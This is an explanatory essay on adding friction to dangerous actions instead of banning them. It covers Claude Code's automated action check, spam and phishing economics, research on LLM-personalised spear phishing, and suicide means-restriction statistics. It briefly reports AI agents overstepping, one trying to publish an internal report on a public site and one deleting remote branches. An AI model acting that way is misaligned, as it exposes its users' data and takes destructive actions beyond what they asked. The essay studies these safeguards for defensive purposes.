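# Does making dangerous AI-assisted actions harder, rather than banning them, reduce harm?

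## What friction is, and how it differs from a ban

Product designers and lawmakers can make a dangerous action harder to carry out without forbidding it. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code is a recent example. It is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as answering questions. In the tool's "auto mode", a second AI model serves as an automated check, a program that allows or blocks each of the riskier actions before it runs, in place of a human. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company designed this check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

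That rule barely slows a user who has already decided to make a transfer, since typing the command takes hardly any time. It is meant for transfers that nobody chose to make. At Anthropic, for example, an agent once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

Friction is the effort, delay, cost or attention that an action requires beyond what the action itself needs. Here it is a manual step, a part of the task that a person must do because the AI or machine will not do it. The friction is asymmetric because it applies to dangerous actions but not safe ones. For example, the agent can still edit files in the project without asking anyone. This asymmetry is meant to burden harmful use more than legitimate use, but it may not always do so, because an engineer with a good reason to send a file outside must type the same command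 as a thief.

Friction comes in other forms too. A confirmation prompt asks the user to approve an action with one click or keystroke. A re-entry step demands more, because the user must do something specific to the action, such as typing the name of the database being deleted. An interlock is a device or program that blocks a machine or action until some condition is met. A quantity limit caps how much a person can obtain or do at once or in a given period. Means restriction, a term from suicide prevention, covers any measure that makes a dangerous method harder to reach without changing anyone's wish to use it.

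### Bans, warnings, taxes and defaults

A ban removes the option for everyone, however good their reason for wanting it. Administrators at a company that uses Claude Code can impose something close to this by writing a "deny" rule into the settings they control. Anthropic states that such a rule blocks the action before the automated check runs and that nobody can override it. But the rule binds only the agent, and an employee can still send the file by hand unless the company also locks down its network. It is therefore useful to specify whom an AI safeguard stops, since a ban on the tool amounts to friction for the person using it.

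A warning adds information without making the action take more effort. If the user has to click it away, it has become a confirmation prompt. A default determines what happens when a person does nothing. Every default adds a little friction to its alternatives, because choosing one of them takes a step or two. A tax charges money but doesn't require labour or attention.

In *Misconceptions about nudges*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) counts an intervention as a nudge if it leaves people free to go their own way at no significant material cost. Warnings, reminders and defaults qualify. Taxes, fines and jail sentences do not, because they impose such costs, and neither do mandates and bans, because they remove the choice. Some forms of friction are nudges and others are not. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler require a nudge to be "easy and cheap to avoid", in a definition reproduced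 in *What Is a Nudge?* Typing one command by hand meets that condition, but a two-week wait or a drive to the next county does not, even though both leave the option open.

Another reason Sunstein gives for preferring measures that leave the option open is that the people who make the rules are sometimes wrong. Officials can be incompetent or corrupt, interest groups can sway them, and they have the same biases as everybody else. A mistaken measure does less damage if people can decline it. Likewise, an automated check that mistakes a harmless upload for a leak does less damage if the user can override it. The argument is weaker when the harm is irreversible and falls on third parties, because the person who would cause it can also decline the measure.

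### Mowshowitz's ladder

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction* (2025), puts legality and effort on a single scale. It has seven steps, and he numbers them from zero:

- 0: automatic, because the act is the default, or someone requires it or subsidises it heavily
- 1: legal, widely available and advertised, with minimal friction
- 2: available and mostly safe to get, but annoying
- 3: illegal or tricky, with some risk of legal trouble or a serious loss of status
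- 4: illegal, and the authorities will try to stop the person or ruin their life (murder, rape)
- 5: states will "move the world" to prevent it (terrorism, nuclear weapons)
- 6: physically impossible (perpetual motion)

An act's place on the scale depends on what happens when somebody tries it, and the law is only one influence on that. Building a house is legal, but Mowshowitz thinks prohibitive conditions can push it to step 3 or even 4. A law that nobody enforces may leave an act below step 2, since many people ignore it.

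Mowshowitz's main advice on harmful conduct is to keep antisocial and destructive acts at step 2 or above, and always higher than the constructive alternatives, because people drift toward whichever option is slightly less trouble. He also warns against treating the scale as a yes-or-no question. His example is sports betting in the United States, which went from step 2 to step 1 when betting apps reached people's phones and advertisements filled the broadcasts. Participation rose sharply, and he considers the change a clear mistake. Yet he does not want betting at step 3. He would let people gamble at physical locations, and would not much mind if a few used technical tricks to get round the rules.

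*Levels of Friction* argues that where friction is necessary, it should often take the form of a price, because the money goes to somebody else, while an hour of paperwork is lost to everyone. One reader on the forum LessWrong replied that a price always weighs more on people who have less money. A price is also weak as a safety measure because it doesn't make people look again at what they are about to do.

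Mowshowitz then claims that current AI moves many acts down the ladder, from step 2 to step 1 or nearly to 0. One of his examples is lawsuits, which are slow and expensive to file, and courts depend on most people not bothering. If AI does the filing, many more suits become worth bringing, and he doubts that giving defendants the same help restores the balance. He thinks the change has already happened to job applications in software, where AI-assisted applications flood the public portals and applicants who use those portals get nowhere. Uplift is the usual word for how much more a person can do with AI than with the tools they already had. He expects more capable systems to threaten steps 3, 4 and 5 as well.

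He supports his argument with examples, not measurements, and the steps don't all depend on the same kind of obstacle. Tedium keeps an act at step 2, and a machine can take over tedious work. Step 4 depends in large part on the fear of prison, which remains when an AI has drafted the plan. If that is right, AI should reduce friction fastest where it consists only of effort, and more slowly where it consists of penalties, scarce materials or identity checks.

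### Where the idea comes from

Mowshowitz starts from Scott Alexander's essay *Beware Trivial Inconveniences* (2009). While visiting China, Alexander got around the state's internet censorship with a free proxy, a service that fetches blocked pages for the user. Chinese citizens who could follow some instructions could do the same. Alexander argues that this didn't concern the government because it wants to stop casual readers. A small inconvenience discourages them, and anyone who bothers to look up a proxy already distrusts the government and probably knows what the foreign sites will say.

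His other examples are more everyday. Companies sell an $800 television with a $200 rebate because they can count on customers not to finish the form. The blog Overcoming Bias had a standing offer to publish contributions emailed to a moderator, but very few people ever sent one, whereas several dozen wrote for the forum Less Wrong once they could post there directly. Alexander admits that embarrassment, as well as effort, played a part in his own case. These are anecdotes, and he writes that he knows of no psychological theory that unifies them. His leading example is censorship, which is awkward for supporters of friction because it shows that friction can serve whoever controls it.

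The essay does contain something close to asymmetric friction. An economist had proposed a shop that would sell products the government would otherwise ban. Alexander suggests putting it at the end of a potholed road and opening it only from two to four on weekdays. That would discourage people from using certain drugs while keeping the drugs available to the "true believers".

Behavioural economists were meanwhile studying the same effect as something to remove. Thaler, in *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), used "sludge" for "nudging for evil", meaning design that makes wise decisions harder. Sunstein, in *Sludge and Ordeals* (2019), applied the word to any friction people meet when they want to go in some direction, for good or ill. By that definition, a cafeteria that steers diners toward salad creates sludge for those who want cake. In *Sludge Audits* (2020), he described sludge as "excessive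 or unjustified frictions", and Atzori, in *Measuring Administrative Friction* (2025), still finds the existing definitions vague. The narrower meaning is more useful here, in which sludge is friction that keeps people from something good for them or owed to them, such as a form so long that a family gives up on free school meals.

Sunstein accepts that friction can serve legitimate ends, such as keeping ineligible people out of a benefit programme, protecting privacy, or restraining people who are acting impulsively or recklessly. But he adds that in most cases these defences look far better in principle than in practice. He was writing about government paperwork, which burdens people asking for ordinary things. A step that appears only before a destructive command is easier to justify, but his warning still applies to any designer who adds one without checking whom it stops.

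A test for telling the good cases from the bad came from five scholars of law and economics. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed "asymmetric paternalism": a rule is justified if it brings a large benefit to people who make errors and costs little or nothing to people who do not. They applied the principle to retirement savings, consumer protection and family law, and pointed to existing regulations that already seemed to satisfy it. The condition is easy to write down. Suppose a share *p* of people would err, each of them gains *B* from the rule, and everyone else loses *C*. The rule does more good than harm when

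*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If one person in twenty errs, *B* has to be more than nineteen times *C*. A ten-second step is then worthwhile if it reliably prevents mistakes that each waste a little over three minutes, and most dangerous mistakes do far more harm than that. Friction may not be worthwhile when errors are very rare or the step seldom catches them, because even a small *C* adds up across everyone who has to take the step.

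Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* describes "coercive paternalists" who think the evidence on human error strengthens the case for going beyond such mild measures to mandates and bans.

### Three kinds of user

Asymmetric paternalism concerns people who would harm themselves by mistake. Dangerous AI-assisted actions often harm someone else, and the user may intend the harm. The effect of friction therefore depends on which of three kinds of user encounters it.

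A user who makes a mistake doesn't intend any harm. They misread a command, mistype a name or approve something out of habit. With an AI agent, the mistake can also start with a vague request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Friction helps this kind of user by drawing their attention to the action. A pause of a few seconds can be enough if the user uses it to read, and users in this position don't try to get around the obstacle.

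The second user acts on impulse or opportunity, and wants to do the thing only now or only while it is easy. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) distinguishes friction that interrupts autopilot from friction that holds people back from temptations they would resist in a calmer state. The two problems need different remedies. Asking an impulsive person whether they are sure may achieve little, because at that moment they are sure, but a waiting period or a longer walk to the shop gives the impulse time to pass. Alexander's casual browsers also belong in this group, although they stop mostly because they lack interest.

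A determined actor is willing to spend substantial time, money or skill to get past an obstacle. Friction makes the harm harder to cause but doesn't change this person's aim, so the likely response is substitution, which means causing the same harm by another method, product, place or supplier. Mowshowitz concedes that a complete defence against a sufficiently determined thief or fraudster is far too expensive, and recommends enough friction that "they don't bother". That works on attackers who are comparing targets, but much less well on those who want a particular one. In AI the most obvious substitute is an open-weight model, whose files are public, so anyone can run it without the developer's safeguards. The prompts, caps and refusals that a company builds into its own service no longer apply when the user switches to such a model, though running a large one takes hardware and some skill,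 which are also forms of friction.

The labels describe a person's approach to one particular act, so the same programmer can be careless one day and spiteful another. AI also blurs the line between opportunists and determined people. Getting past a long series of obstacles used to take patience, which most opportunists lack. If an agent does the tedious work, someone with a passing motive can get as far as only a determined person could before.

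## How extra effort reduces harm, with a worked calculation

Extra effort can reduce harm in five ways. It can make an act require more time, work or money; delay the act until an impulse passes; draw the person's attention to what they are doing; make it more likely that somebody sees or records them; or limit how often they can repeat it. One obstacle often does several of these at once. A locked cabinet in a shop, for instance, makes the customer wait a few minutes and brings over a member of staff who sees them. The distinction matters because careless, opportunistic and determined users respond to different ones.

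### Price

Economists add the effort an act takes to any money it takes, and expect people to do it less as the total rises. Psychologists have a similar rule, which Clark Hull called the "law of less work" in 1943. When two routes lead to the same reward, an animal gradually learns to take the one that requires less work.

The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, applied the economic version to online crime. An attacker who wants money continues only while the average gain from an attack exceeds its average cost, or E{G} − C > 0. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning stolen access into cash. Herley argues that these costs matter, although people often treat them as negligible. If an attack really cost nothing, he says, criminals would attack everyone continuously, and we would have to explain why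 there is so little spam.

Criminologists use the same idea in situational crime prevention, which means changing the places and objects that offenders encounter rather than trying to change the offenders. Cornish and Clarke (2003) sorted its methods into 25 techniques under five headings. Current British police guidance, the College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?*, includes their scheme. One heading, "increase the effort", covers locks and screens, entry phones, ticket checks at exits, street closures, and controls on tools and weapons.

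According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps*, anti-robbery screens in London post offices reduced robberies by 40 percent, and airport screening in the early 1970s helped reduce hijackings worldwide from about 70 a year to 15. The handbook collects measures that worked and gives no comparison groups for these figures, so the figures are better evidence that effort can deter crime than of how much it usually does.

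Requiring more effort deters opportunists, and it deters determined people when an easier target would suit them just as well. It does little to prevent mistakes, because someone who deletes the wrong database isn't deciding whether the gain is worth the effort.

### Delay and attention

A delay can prevent an impulsive act if the wish to do it fades before the wait ends. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes earlier uses of time limits, lockouts and delayed access in digital-wellbeing tools and on social media. Someone who has planned an act for months can plan for the wait too. A delay helps a careless user only if something reveals the mistake during the wait, as when a cloud service keeps deleted files for 30 days and the owner notices that they are missing.

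The effect of a delay also depends on where people wait. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that in Britain, organisers schedule the arrival and departure of rival football fans to avoid the waiting periods that lead to trouble, and that a last bus right after the pubs close is meant to prevent brawls. A delay may calm an angry person who has yet to get a weapon, but it probably won't calm two angry crowds kept side by side.

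Forced attention helps most with mistakes. Accuracy prompts, which ask people to consider whether a news story is true, can improve the quality of what they share afterwards. Some AI systems that give advice use a "cognitive forcing function", such as requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the system's. These measures do little to stop someone who knows what they are doing and wants to do it. They also slow down people who would have acted sensibly anyway, and *Who Thinks First?* (2026) concedes that constraints meant to make room for thought can add unnecessary delay.

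### Exposure and repetition

Some people would gladly make the effort but don't want to be identified. When Caller-ID first went on sale, in New Jersey in the late 1980s, obscene phone calls fell by a quarter. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists this under "increase the effort", but Caller-ID showed the caller's number to the person who answered and didn't make dialling any harder.

Obstacles can also increase the physical risk to an offender. Police in Los Angeles used barriers to turn streets into dead ends in the ten-block area with the city's highest level of drive-by shootings. Gang members who drove in then had to leave the same way, past targets who might have their own guns ready. The area had seven homicides in 1989 and one in the two years after the barriers went up, with no evidence that the killings had moved to another neighbourhood. These numbers are small, and an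 unusually violent area might have calmed somewhat anyway. But homicides rose to their earlier level after the police removed the barriers, which is harder to explain by chance.

Exposure affects both opportunists and determined people who need to stay unidentified. It doesn't prevent mistakes, although a record makes them easier to find and undo. A manual step in an AI tool adds some exposure, because an employee who types the command to send a file outside the company can't easily blame the agent.

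Limiting how many times an action can be repeated caps the harm that comes from volume, as when a fraudster sends a million messages or a careless user's agent repeats the same error in a loop. It doesn't stop someone who needs to act only once.

### The harm formula

Whether an obstacle is worthwhile depends on how many users of each kind encounter it and how much harm they would do. For each group, let *N* be the number of attempts, *h* the harm per attempt, *d* the share who give up at the obstacle, and *s* the share of those who then do the same harm another way. Then

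*harm averted* = Σ *N* × *h* × *d* × (1 − *s*)

where the sum runs over the groups. The net benefit is this sum minus the burden, which is the number of legitimate uses times the cost per use.

Take 1,000 attempts at some dangerous act. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | *N* | *h* | *d* | *s* | Attempts stopped | Harm without friction | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
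| Mistakes | 700 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 280 | 700 | 280 |
| Opportunistic | 250 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 500 | 200 |
| Determined | 50 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 381 | 2,200 | 500 |

When they meet the obstacle, 410 people give up, but 29 of them do the harm another way, so friction stops 381 attempts, or 38%. It averts only 500 of the 2,200 units of harm, or 23%, because the determined group, which makes 5% of the attempts but does 45% of the harm, mostly carries on. A company that reports how many attempts its safeguards blocked will therefore tend to overstate their value. It may well report 410 rather than 381, because it can see who gave up but seldom who then did the harm another way.

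The result depends heavily on how much harm a determined person does. Here is the same calculation with other values of *h* for that group:

| *h* for determined actors | Total harm | Harm averted | Share averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,300 | 482 | 37% |
| 20 | 2,200 | 500 | 23% |
| 100 | 6,200 | 580 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 51,200 | 1,480 | 3% |

Once *h* passes 24, the 50 determined attempts do more harm than the other 950 together. As *h* rises further, the share of harm averted falls toward 2%, which is *d* × (1 − *s*) for the determined group, but the total amount averted keeps rising. At *h* = 1,000, stopping a single determined attempt prevents 1,000 units of harm, about twice what friction prevents among everybody else. Friction can therefore be well worth having against a rare catastrophe even if it leaves nearly all of the risk in place.

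A designer can use the same numbers to decide where to put further work. If a clearer message stops 50% of the mistakes instead of 40%, it averts another 70 units, whatever the determined group does. Closing off some alternatives, so that *s* for determined actors falls from 0.8 to 0.4, averts another 40 units at *h* = 20 and 2,000 at *h* = 1,000.

AI can also change the inputs. If an agent does the tedious part of getting past the obstacle, *d* for opportunists might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Friction would then prevent 40 units of harm in that group instead of 200, and 15% of total harm instead of 23%.

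### How certain the inputs are

The hardest input to estimate is *s*. Criminologists call substitution displacement. According to Ronald Clarke, removing an opportunity moves a crime if opportunity merely determines when and where the crime occurs, but should reduce crime without moving it if opportunity is one of the causes. Clarke and his colleagues left open which was true in 1976, but he and Marcus Felson later answered that opportunity is a cause, in a British Home Office report (1998). Their answer doesn't give a value for *s*, which varies with the act and the person. Researchers have measured it for several methods of suicide, while methamphetamine producers are known for switching ingredients.

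The formula also assumes that a substitute is exactly as harmful as the original. If people move to something worse, the friction can do net harm. The formula also leaves out that the remaining attackers may choose their targets differently. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, argues that an attacker who must spend effort on each victim has to pick victims of above-average value. In that case, friction reduces the number of attacks but raises the average harm of those still worth making.

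The burden on legitimate users is easier to calculate. Let one unit of harm be an hour of repair work, and suppose that legitimate users take the same action 100,000 times. If the obstacle adds ten seconds each time, they lose 278 hours in total, which is 222 fewer than the 500 hours of repair work it prevents. At 18 seconds the two are equal, and at 30 seconds users lose 833 hours. This calculation assumes that every legitimate user perseveres. If some give up, the value of their work is lost, which may be far more than a few seconds.

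### Costs paid every time and costs paid once

For people who cause harm in bulk, *d* depends on whether they pay the cost at every act or only once. Suppose someone gains *g* from each act, pays *c* each time and pays *F* once at the start. They profit from *n* acts if

*n*(*g* − *c*) > *F*

If *c* is larger than *g*, they never recover *F*, however many acts they carry out. If *c* is smaller, they recover *F* after *F*/(*g* − *c*) acts and profit from every act after that.

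In bulk email, even a tiny *c* can wipe out the revenue. Schneier's *The Economics of Spam* quotes figures from researchers who infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam for an online pharmacy. Almost 350 million emails led to 28 sales, which would have brought in $2,731.88, or less than a thousandth of a cent per email. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would have come to about $3,500, more than the revenue. A fraudster who sends one false invoice for $50,000 wouldn't be deterred by that charge, or even by a charge of $100.

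Such a charge looks worthwhile on paper. Rao and Reiley estimated in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise collect about $200 million a year worldwide.

It is hard to make spammers pay. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should solve a puzzle for each email, which would take processing time instead of money. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated that the puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds to make most spam unprofitable, which would also limit each machine to 2,000 emails a day. But spammers can hijack other people's computers to solve the puzzles. If they hijacked a million machines, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would require a puzzle that takes nearly six minutes, which would limit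 each machine to 250 emails a day.

The average machine sent about 60 legitimate emails a day at the time, so this limit was only about four times normal use, and many honest senders were well above average. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the two puzzles would inconvenience 5% and 13% of legitimate users in the hours when they were sending. They concluded that such a scheme would be plausible only if the gap between what honest and abusive senders can do were many orders of magnitude. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a similar risk in scholarly publishing, where sophisticated participants may adapt to a control while it continues to burden ordinary users.

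A one-time cost, by contrast, would keep out small operators but leave the largest ones in business. Suppose getting past an obstacle takes $5,000 of programming, and a spammer earns a hundredth of a cent per message. The spammer would recover the money after 50 million messages, and the Storm campaign sent about seven times that many in under a month.

Neither kind of extra effort does much to deter a person with a single valuable aim, unless the effort required is large. The calculation is also less useful for people who don't want money. Herley mentions the attackers who spent several hours breaking into the journalist Matt Honan's accounts and then wiped his devices, for no financial gain.

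### What AI does to the cost per target

Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost. An attack is not scalable if the attacker must repeat work for each target, so defenders should look for ways to impose such work. He suggests, for example, creating fake bank accounts that look real but yield nothing. Attackers would waste effort on these accounts, which honest customers would never encounter.

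He counted spear phishing (fraudulent email tailored to its recipient) among the non-scalable attacks, because somebody had to research every victim. Now an attacker can set up an AI system once and have it do most of that research. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested such a system on 7,741 people at a university, as part of its security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). Starting from only an email address, the system searched the web, wrote a profile of the person and composed a message, for less than $0.03 per person. Writing 100 such emails by hand took nearly 12 hours.

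Generic emails drew clicks from 3.9% of recipients, AI-personalised emails from 10.0% and personalised emails written by people from 24.2%. If the writers' time costs $20 an hour, a click costs about $10 with human-written emails and 30 cents with AI-personalised ones.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found no gap in persuasiveness between emails from the AI and those from human experts. Both had a click rate of 54%, against 12% for a control group. They divided only 101 people among four groups, so the university study is the better guide to the size of the effect. However, Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models on their own hardware, and stronger ones would probably narrow the gap.

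Cheaper attempts also make more people worth attacking. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) showed that when potential victims are rare, most of them are protected because attackers lose money on every failed attempt. Suppose one person in 10,000 would fall for a scheme, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. The attacker has to find a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among victims as among everyone else. If the cost of an attempt falls from $2.40, the price of a hand-written email at $20 an hour, to three cents, the attacker needs only one success in 1,600. The trait then has to be only about six times as common among victims, so *N* in the harm formula is larger.

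Some steps still take effort for each victim. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves rely on "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form that nobody can recall. A mule can handle one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. Herley concluded that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does. He was writing before AI agents, which may make mules easier to recruit. Even so, a bank that holds a suspicious outgoing transfer for a day adds friction to a step that the thief must repeat for every victim.

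## Keeping dangerous means out of reach: evidence from suicide prevention

Suicide is one of the few harms for which researchers can estimate *s*, the share of people who switch to another method, because death records include the method. Governments and transport operators have restricted particular methods at known dates, so researchers can compare deaths from the restricted method and from every other method in the years before and after.

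Means restriction depends on two claims made in *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, that suicidal crises are usually short and that people seem to prefer a particular method. If both are true, an obstacle can delay an attempt until the danger passes, and many people won't look for another method in the meantime. Some people have more than one crisis, so the review goes too far in saying that a crisis won't recur once someone has come through it, but the argument requires only that many people don't have another. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, add that some people who switch methods will survive the attempt. Counting deaths rather than attempts takes this into account.

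### The British gas supply

In the early 1960s, the gas piped into British homes contained carbon monoxide, and many people used it to end their lives. The industry then gradually removed the carbon monoxide. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that gas accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Over the same years, annual suicides by all methods fell from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries.

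In *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, Kreitman (1976) showed that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of domestic gas fell. He argued that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary organisations could have produced such changes. Few people now doubt that the less toxic gas nearly ended suicide by gas, but there is still dispute over how many people who would have used gas killed themselves another way.

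Clarke and Mayhew concluded that there was no displacement, but a rough calculation from their totals leaves room for some. Gas accounted for about 40% of the 5,714 suicides, or 2,286, but the total fell by only 2,021, so suicides by other methods must have risen by about 265, or 8%. If all of those were people who would otherwise have used gas, *s* was about 0.12.

The true figure could be higher or lower, because nobody knows how many suicides by other methods there would have been anyway. Kreitman and Platt's *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* gives a reason to think it was lower. Unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971, and suicides by methods other than gas tended to rise and fall with unemployment (a correlation of 0.88 for 1955–1980, and 0.70 for 1964–1974). Some of the extra deaths may therefore have come from a worsening economy rather than from people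 switching methods.

Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, analysed the figures by age and sex and attributed only part of the fall in suicides to the change in the gas supply. Among women and younger men, a rise in drug overdoses partly offset the fall in gas deaths. Among older men, overdoses rose only slightly and suicides by all the remaining methods fell, which the change in the gas supply can't easily explain. Something else was apparently reducing suicide among older men, and if it also affected other groups, it may have hidden some switching to other methods. Drug availability doesn't explain why overdoses rose more among younger men than older men either, since doctors prescribed the relevant drugs more often to older men.

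Other countries had less encouraging results. Lim and colleagues could compare rates before and after the change in 13 countries, counting England and Wales, Scotland, and Northern Ireland as three. Gas suicides fell in all 13. Suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and showed no clear change in three. They put the rise in England and Wales at 28%, much more than the 8% implied by Clarke and Mayhew's totals, probably because the underlying data cover different years. In the Netherlands, gas suicides almost disappeared, yet the overall suicide rate rose by 31% between 1962 and 1973. Lim and colleagues attribute this to unrelated trends, such as wider access to psychiatric drugs, and they may be right. Even so, the British case is one of the more favourable ones.

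They also tested whether people switched to other methods after 29 restrictions on gases, pesticides and medicines. Suicides by the restricted poison fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 people, and suicides by all other methods fell by a median of 0.09. They fitted a line relating the two sets of changes, where a slope of −1 would mean that every suicide averted was replaced by one using another method. The slope was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14, and they concluded that the changes in suicides by other methods were coincidental.

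This test could miss a fair amount of switching between methods. Its explanatory variable is the change in suicides by other methods, which varies widely for unrelated reasons (the middle half of the values run from a fall of 2.22 to a rise of 1.65), and that noise flattens the slope of the line. The medians are better evidence that full substitution isn't the norm, though they are a poor guide to any single country.

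### Removing the means and obstructing them

In the gas case, the dangerous product was removed from people's homes. Nobody had to make more effort or wait longer to use it, so the case doesn't test friction. In the harm formula, removing a means sets *d*, the share who give up, close to 1 and leaves only *s* to estimate, whereas with friction both are uncertain.

Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) cover both kinds of measure in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, a review of 20 earlier reviews that included 179 separate studies. They rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, usually because the reviewers hadn't registered a plan in advance and hadn't explained why they excluded each study. Some of the older reviews were written before these steps were expected. Skipping them makes selective reporting harder to rule out, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.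 Most of the underlying studies are also observational, so other changes at the same time could account for part of any effect.

Pesticides allow a comparison between removing a dangerous means and making it harder to get, because some governments banned the most hazardous products and others only required buyers to hold an occupational licence. The evidence for bans is good. In the better studies that Steeg and colleagues report, pesticide suicides fell by 28–61% and suicides overall by 7–45%. Sri Lanka had 19,800 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous decade, a fall that Lim and colleagues link to its series of bans. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* reports that some people switched to another method, but the rise in suicides by that method was small compared with the fall in poisonings.

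Licensing has a more mixed record. After Finland introduced a licence for one pesticide in 1960, suicides with it fell from 1.71 per 100,000 people to 0.32 by 1973, and suicides by other methods stayed about the same in the first years. Britain licensed another product in 1972, and deaths rose from between five and ten in 1971 to 30 in 1977. Ireland followed in 1975, and deaths rose from seven in the year before the licence to 13 in the year after. The British and Irish numbers don't show that licences work, but they are too small to rule it out. Steeg and colleagues describe a review of five studies of rules that reduced access to pesticides without banning them. Only one of the five was large enough to detect an effect, and it found none. One likely reason is that a licence doesn't stop the rest of a farmer's household from reaching a product already in the shed.

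### Barriers and platform doors

A barrier at a place where people have jumped is friction in a fuller sense, because the method remains available but using it means getting past the barrier or travelling somewhere else. Steeg and colleagues found large effects at the protected sites. In one high-quality review that combined 12 studies, the death rate after sites were protected was 0.09 times the earlier rate, a fall of 91% (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27). In a moderate-quality review that combined 11 studies, it was 0.24 times the earlier rate, a fall of 76%. These results are far from independent, since all ten reviews on jumping draw on the same 22 studies, but an effect of this size is unlikely to be only a coincidence of timing.

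The amount of displacement is less certain. A meta-analysis of seven studies found no significant increase at other sites, but its best estimate was a 46% rise. The confidence interval ran from a 16% fall to a 154% rise, so the analysis could easily have missed a real increase. Another review found 86% fewer deaths at the protected sites and 44% more at sites nearby. Lim and colleagues cite the same figures and a net fall of 28% in all suicides by jumping.

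These three figures give a rough value for *s*. Suppose that before the barriers went up, the unprotected sites had *x* deaths for every death at the protected ones. Then

0.86 − 0.44*x* = 0.28(1 + *x*)

which makes *x* about 0.8. The extra deaths elsewhere are 0.44 × 0.8, or about 0.35, for every 0.86 prevented, so *s* is roughly 0.4. This treats the whole rise nearby as displacement, when some of it may have happened anyway, and it ignores people who turned to a different method. Even so, a barrier that displaces four deaths in ten prevents the other six.

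Platform screen doors on railways, which open only when a train has stopped, also reduced deaths where operators installed them. Steeg and colleagues found no evidence that suicides moved to other railway sites, though this is based on only a few studies, some of which cover a single network. Full-height doors worked better than half-height ones, and full barriers at other sites worked better than partial ones, so the effect seems to depend partly on how hard a barrier is to get past. Full-height doors may work so well because they come close to removing the means of suicide at a platform.

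Evidence on gun laws in general is much weaker. A recent review of 27 studies, discussed by Steeg and colleagues, found fewer suicides after various restrictions, but the effects were small and the research methods had serious limitations. People may also be more likely to switch to another method in some places. *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada* reports that another method appears to have replaced firearms among some groups after new gun laws.

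### Handgun waiting periods

Handgun waiting periods come closest to testing the effect of delay alone. Buyers must wait, typically two to seven days, between purchasing a handgun and receiving it, but the wait itself doesn't prevent anyone from owning one or require extra work.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, used every change in American states' waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. They compared changes in deaths between states that adopted a waiting period and other states, adjusting for background checks, income, alcohol consumption and other differences. Waiting periods were associated with 7–11% fewer gun suicides. But that estimate did not hold when they allowed each state its own long-run trend, and in some versions of the analysis people partly switched to other methods.

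States choose when to pass laws, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed new five-day waits on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. They found a 6% fall in gun suicides. This is a better test because those states hadn't chosen the wait, although the same law also required background checks.

Other researchers have since used different data. Edwards and colleagues studied the years 1990–2013 (Medical Xpress, 2018). Arnold and Priestley did a county-level study, summarised by the data archive ICPSR in *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026). *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) goes back to 1959 and covers repeals as well as adoptions. It also gives the range that Edwards and colleagues found. *Imperfect Synthetic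 Controls* (Powell, 2026) examines Wisconsin, which repealed its 48-hour wait in 2015.

| Study | Change in law | Gun suicides | Other suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and colleagues | Delay in force | 2–7% lower | No corresponding rise |
| Arnold and Priestley | Delay in force | About 5% lower | All suicides together 2% lower |
| Hadah and colleagues | Adoption | 12% lower | No rise |
| Hadah and colleagues | Repeal | 4.5% higher | 12.6% higher |
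| Powell | Repeal in Wisconsin | About 30% higher (handguns only) | Not estimated |

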